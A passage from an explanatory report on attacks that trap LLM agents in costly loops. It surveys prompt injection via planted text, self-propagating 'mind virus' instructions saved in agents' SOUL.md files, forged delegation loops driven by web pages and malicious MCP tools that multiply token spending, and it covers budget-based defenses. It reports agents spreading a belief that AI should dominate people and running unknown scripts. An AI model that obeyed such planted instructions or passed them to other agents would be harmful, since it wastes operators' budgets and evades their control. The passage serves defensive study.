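Agents may also communicate in places their operators didn't set up as channels. For example, the OpenAI agents that De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia studied helped one another on a public wiki without being asked to cooperate. Agents that are supposed to be isolated could similarly exchange messages through any folder or web page they can all edit.

Rules for approved channels, such as requiring mentions in Slack or capping the turns in a group chat, don't apply to a board like that. Restricting network and file access can keep agents from reaching a shared place to write. A budget for each agent's total model use would apply wherever the agent posted, and a combined budget for all the agents would also limit the total cost of the exchange.

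## Loops started on purpose

An outsider can start a loop without access to an agent's code. The nine-day relay between Ash and Flux began when a person asked for it. Someone who wants to waste an agent's budget or disable it can post in a channel the agent reads, plant text where the agent will find it, or supply a tool the agent uses.

Turn admission checks only the message that starts a turn. A stranger's post has to pass the sender list and the mention requirement, but planted text avoids both checks because the agent reads it during a turn that somebody else has properly started. If an owner asks an agent to compare product reviews, the software checks the owner's message but not the reviews. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads as part of its work, and the model may follow them.

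On a server where each agent has a different owner, an attacker can also add their own agent. The other agents' software will treat its messages like those of any other bot.

### Instructions that spread between agents

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an instruction that makes an agent keep feeding the same instruction back to itself and pass it to every other agent it can message. An agent caught in this loop stops doing useful work, and the paper calls it blocked. If every agent that receives the instruction complies, it eventually blocks all the agents that the first one can reach, directly or through others.

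The researchers built groups of three, five and ten agents in AutoGen and in CAMEL, another open-source framework. The agents shared their chat history and broadcast their messages. In each trial, the researchers gave the instruction to one randomly chosen agent and measured what share of the group ended up blocked. They compared this instruction with a simpler injected command that told agents to repeat an action and spread the command. The table shows the averages over ten trials with ten agents.

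| Model | CORBA, AutoGen | CORBA, CAMEL | Simpler command, AutoGen | Simpler command, CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 76% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 56% | 54% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30% | 36% | 31% | 39% |

CORBA usually blocked more agents, but with GPT-3.5-turbo the simpler command blocked more at every group size. CORBA was also faster, reaching its peak in the groups of ten after an average of 1.9 turns, compared with more than three for the simpler command.

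The researchers then restricted which agents could message each other, arranging them in a chain, a ring, a tree, a star or a random network. The star was the most vulnerable, with 92% to 98% of agents blocked, depending on the model. The random network was among the least vulnerable, with 67% to 75% blocked. In a star, every message passes through one central agent, so the instruction can reach any agent in at most two steps. An orchestrator that assigns all the work is in the same central position. A shared channel without mention gating may be even more vulnerable, because every agent reads every post directly.

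All of these models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The study also counted blocked agents, which doesn't show how many messages they sent or what they cost. A blocked agent produces roughly the same text that it received, so a simple detector that compares messages could catch it, until an attacker tells the agents to reword the instruction each time.

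### Instructions that survive a restart

Clearing the conversation should remove an instruction that exists only in the chat. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that agents save in their own files, where they can survive a restart. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers had a language model write candidate instructions, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best ones over several rounds.

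Their first experiment used six agents working on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent's standing instructions contained a belief and the goal of spreading it. The researchers removed all this agent's tools except direct messages, so it was in much the same position as an outsider's agent that can only post. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

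Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents turned from their coding tasks to a project for translating whale calls. The belief that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted the belief when the first agent could message only one other, which then had to pass it to the rest.

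The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, took ten turns each, and then lost their conversation but kept their files. If the instruction had infected the second agent, that agent went on to meet new agents. These instructions also told agents to do something else, for example create a file that advertised a cryptocurrency or run an installation script from an unknown source.

The setup imitated OpenClaw, which includes a file named `SOUL.md` in an agent's standing instructions every time the agent starts. Where an agent saved the instruction made a large difference.

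| Agent carrying the instruction | Infected the next agent | Failed because the carrier didn't pass it on | Failed because the recipient didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, instruction in `SOUL.md` | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, instruction in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that saved the instruction in an ordinary file often missed or ignored it when they next started, but only 12% of the later carriers had saved it that way. The other 88% had saved it in `SOUL.md`.

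Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an instruction that infects each new contact with probability p tends to spread if carriers meet more than 1/p agents. The threshold is again a reproduction number of 1, here counting infections instead of replies. An infected agent needs to meet two others if p is 55% and six if p is 17%. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably, but wouldn't rule it out.

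Adding a short paragraph about mind viruses to each new agent's standing instructions was more effective. It stopped the action instructions from spreading, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. The researchers then tested more than 150 instructions designed to get past the warning, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first recipient. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

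Without the warning, resistance varied between models, and more capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instruction even when the researchers had put it in the agent's own `SOUL.md`, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a coding task spread the instruction less, mainly because the task distracted them. Telling agents they were on a social network also reduced the spread, because they trusted the messages less.

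In another variant, agents had to fetch their messages with a tool instead of finding them in the prompt, much as an agent polls a forum. The researchers don't list this among the changes that clearly affected the spread, so there is no good reason to rely on it for protection.

Spreading through public posts was much harder. The same method of developing instructions failed on a local imitation of Moltbook. The researchers had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only by adding an installation script that overwrote the agent's `SOUL.md`, a technique closer to that of an ordinary computer virus.

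The researchers also searched posts from Moltbook itself up to March 18, 2026. About 2,000 posts from roughly 400 accounts seemed to be attempts to start something of this kind, but they found no convincing case of an instruction passing from agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts that posted in step produced most of the messages. A few other agents joined in but stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The researchers note that an attacker can flood a forum with automated posts without any agent's cooperation.

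### A forged reason to delegate

Web pages can also trick agents into delegating work in a circle. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a team of agents with CrewAI, an open-source framework in which agents have roles and can delegate tasks to one another. The attacker in their test controlled only web pages. In this attack, a user asked the team to read customer reviews before buying a product:

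1. The shopping agent followed a planted link to a fake review site, which asked for the agent's role and required a second agent to verify the request.
2. The shopping agent gave its role and delegated the verification to a research agent.
3. The research agent opened a second fake site, which used the stolen role to claim that the shopping agent had an unfinished task.
4. The research agent delegated this task back to the shopping agent, which was still waiting for the research agent's answer.

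CrewAI treats a delegation as a tool call, and the model provider requires an answer to every tool call before the conversation continues. When the shopping agent made another call while its first delegation was still open, the provider rejected the request and the run crashed, ending the loop. Malla and Siby counted the crash as a successful attack. It limits the bill, but the user gets no reviews and no purchase.

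The researchers ran 144 trials, 12 for each combination of model and setting. In one setting, they added safety warnings to the agents' prompts, such as an instruction to ignore directions embedded in web pages. In another, they turned on CrewAI's reasoning mode, which makes an agent write a plan before it acts.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | With warnings | With reasoning mode | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
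| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warnings clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, reducing crashes from 12 in 12 trials to 1. Crashes fell only from 10 to 8 for GPT-5.2 and from 7 to 5 for GPT-5.4. With so few trials, chance could explain either of these smaller changes. The reasoning mode didn't help any of the three vulnerable models. In some trials, the plan strengthened the agents' belief that the attacker's task was a real requirement.

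Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached the second site, and in 92% of its trials it warned the user about the suspicious request. But it refused to reveal its role only when given the added warnings. With ordinary prompts or the reasoning mode, it had already told the first site its role every time, so Malla and Siby think a less obvious trick could succeed.

The GPT agents never warned the user, even when they resisted the attack. An operator would see only a technical error. If the operator's software automatically restarted crashed runs, the agents might visit the same pages and crash again, so the task's budget would need to apply to all attempts combined.

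Ordinary code could have prevented this loop by refusing to delegate work to an agent already waiting further up the same chain. Path checks like this and the one in Bernstein's mail software suit delegation better than conversation, because returning an answer ends a delegation instead of starting another. Attackers could still send work through many different agents, so the chain would also need a maximum length.

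### Why a cap on each response isn't enough

Model providers let developers cap the length of a single response, but an attacker who supplies one of an agent's tools can make the agent produce many responses. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

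In one experiment, a malicious tool returned the correct result only after a series of calls. Until then, it sent progress notices that prompted the agent to call it again, and it required the agent to include a long piece of text in each call. A limit of M tokens per response still allows up to nM tokens over n responses. M was 16,384 in the experiment, and on one set of tasks Llama-3.3-70B produced an average of 81,830 tokens per request, equivalent to about five full responses.

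The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which went from 87 output tokens per request to 57,255. At the Sonnet price of $15 per million output tokens, that would raise the output cost from about a tenth of a cent to 86 cents. The ratio is so large partly because the normal answers were very short, but even the smallest increase was about 66-fold. The agents usually still completed the task, so a user who checked only the final answer would notice nothing wrong.

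The attack could also get past some repetition detectors. Every call includes a new step number, so no two are identical, and the tool reports progress each time. A budget for the whole run would stop the loop whatever the tool reported.

### An untested combination

No published test appears to have attacked a shared channel with mention gating and limits on pairs of bots switched on. *ClawWorm* (2026) may come closest in setting. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, it studied self-spreading attacks among OpenClaw agents, partly through conversations in messaging apps. The experiments described above used group chats within agent frameworks, direct messages, web pages or tools, so they give only indirect evidence about these controls.

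Mention gating would probably stop careless attacks, such as an instruction to post to the room without naming anyone, because those posts wouldn't trigger the other agents. But an attacker can get past the check by telling each agent to name its neighbors. Sender lists would be stronger against a stranger's first message but weaker afterwards, because the next message would come from an agent that the others already permit.

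Rate limits on each pair of agents are unlikely to stop the initial spread. In one exchange published by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the second agent adopted the instruction after four messages, too few to reach OpenClaw's default limit of 20 events a minute. The limits would also allow a great deal of traffic after that, because each pair has its own limit.

A budget for the original request would end a chain of replies that stayed in the channel. But an instruction saved in an agent's files could restart the chain the next day with a new budget, unless the operator blocked such changes to the files or stored the old count with them.

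A useful test would run the same attack with each control on and off, and measure how many turns the attack caused and what they cost. It would also need to count the legitimate messages the controls blocked, because otherwise a channel that drops everything would get a perfect score.

### Bounded Autonomy

One defense that researchers have tested under attack combines a budget with independent checks on progress. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) places this defense in software outside the agent, so its limits don't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

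Before the agent starts, this software loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. For each subtask, the plan specifies which tools the agent may use and how the software will check that the work is done. The agent can decide how to carry out a subtask but can't add new ones. To confirm that the agent has changed a booking, for example, the software checks the airline's records instead of relying on the agent's report. It then passes only a short summary to the next subtask, leaving out the old conversation and anything an attacker has added to it.

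Each subtask receives a budget once:

budget = (1 + safety margin) × the larger of normal demand and the first call's maximum cost

The software estimates normal demand from earlier runs without attacks. If normal demand is 20,000 tokens, the first call could use at most 6,000 and the margin is 10%, the subtask gets 22,000 tokens. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't increase this limit. As in Khan's library, the software reserves enough tokens for each call in advance.

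The software suspends a subtask if it detects repeated calls without progress or if the subtask's budget runs out. It can then try to recover the subtask, using a separate allowance that all subtasks share. It rebuilds the agent's context from verified records and checks what the agent has already done, so that the agent doesn't repeat a payment or a booking. Recovery can't refill the subtask's budget or the shared allowance, and the number of attempts is limited. Total usage, including recovery, therefore stays under one cap.

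Chen and colleagues tested the design on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use tools. They compared it with an agent that had the same plan but no budgets, checks or recovery. Without an attack, the protection barely changed token use and did not lower the overall completion rate. With Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of the tasks, and the protected one used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the protected version completed 86% instead of 83% and used 1.4% fewer tokens. Results varied by task type. On telecom tasks, for example, the protected Qwen agent used 9.1% more tokens and completed 84% instead of 87%.

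The researchers then fed the agents bad tool results. The table shows the strongest version of each attack on Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack, the unprotected agent used 179,400 tokens per task.

| Attack | Tokens, unprotected | Tokens, protected | Reduction | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Junk text added to up to four results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 14 points lower |
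| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 5 points higher |

The false errors are the closest to a loop, and the protection saved the least against them, removing about 11,100 of the roughly 38,900 tokens they added per task. But this attack ended by itself after four errors, so it doesn't show what would happen if the errors continued. In that case, an unprotected agent might keep retrying indefinitely, and a fixed budget would save far more.

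The design also depends on conditions that a chat room rarely provides. One operator has to control every call to a model or tool, know the subtasks in advance and have reliable records for checking them. An airline can check a booking against its records, but a discussion among agents on Discord has no comparable record to check against. The researchers also used the same fixed attacks on both versions, so the results don't show how much damage an attacker could do by adapting to the budgets.

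### Turning limits against their users

A limit that stops an attack may also stop the work the attacker wanted to disrupt. Chen and colleagues measured something close to this by turning off recovery in their protected agent. The agent then completed 21% to 31% of its tasks, averaged over the strengths of each attack, compared with 55% to 64% with recovery on. Simply ending the run when its budget runs out would control the cost, but the attacker would still have stopped most of the tasks.

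A shared budget is the easiest target. Suppose several people share an agent that has $10 of credit and no other limit, and anyone in the channel can trigger it. If an attacker can make each request cost 86 cents, as in the Mistral Large example, 12 requests will use up the credit at no cost to the attacker, and nobody else will get an answer.

The owner could reserve $8 for known users and let everyone else share the remaining $2. A separate allowance for each stranger would be less safe because an attacker could create more accounts. The reserve wouldn't protect against planted text or a malicious tool, because either would spend from the known users' share. A cap of 50 cents on each request would reduce that damage, since an attacker would have to affect 16 requests to use up the $8.

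An attacker may also be able to exploit cooldowns by making two legitimate agents exceed their limit. Under OpenClaw's default rule, the attacker's own bot can exhaust only the limits on pairs it belongs to, which leaves other agents free to talk. But the attacker could, for example, ask a testing agent to send the release agent 21 results in separate messages. The last message would start the cooldown, and for the next minute the software would drop everything between the two agents, including a warning that the new version was failing. If the release agent answered each message, 11 results would be enough.

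The attacker could keep the agents from messaging each other most of the time by repeating the request after each cooldown. If each burst took five seconds, the software would block the pair for 60 of every 65 seconds, or 92% of the time. Restricting who can give the testing agent instructions would prevent the direct version of this attack. Combining routine results into one message would make the attack harder to trigger by any route. The operator could also give urgent warnings a separate, smaller allowance.

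Termination conditions need similar protection. Anyone who can post a stop word can end a group chat, unless the software checks who wrote it. An attacker could also post the same message three times to set off a repetition detector. It would be better to ignore that sender's messages than to pause the whole room.

Attackers can also target recovery. In the design by Chen and colleagues, all subtasks share one recovery allowance and one limit on attempts, so an attacker who keeps disrupting an early subtask could leave nothing for later ones. In their tests, agents used an average of 19% to 39% of the allowance, depending on the attack, which suggests that it seldom ran out. Reserving part of the allowance for each subtask would protect better against this, but some of it would go unused, as happens when parallel agents divide a budget in advance.
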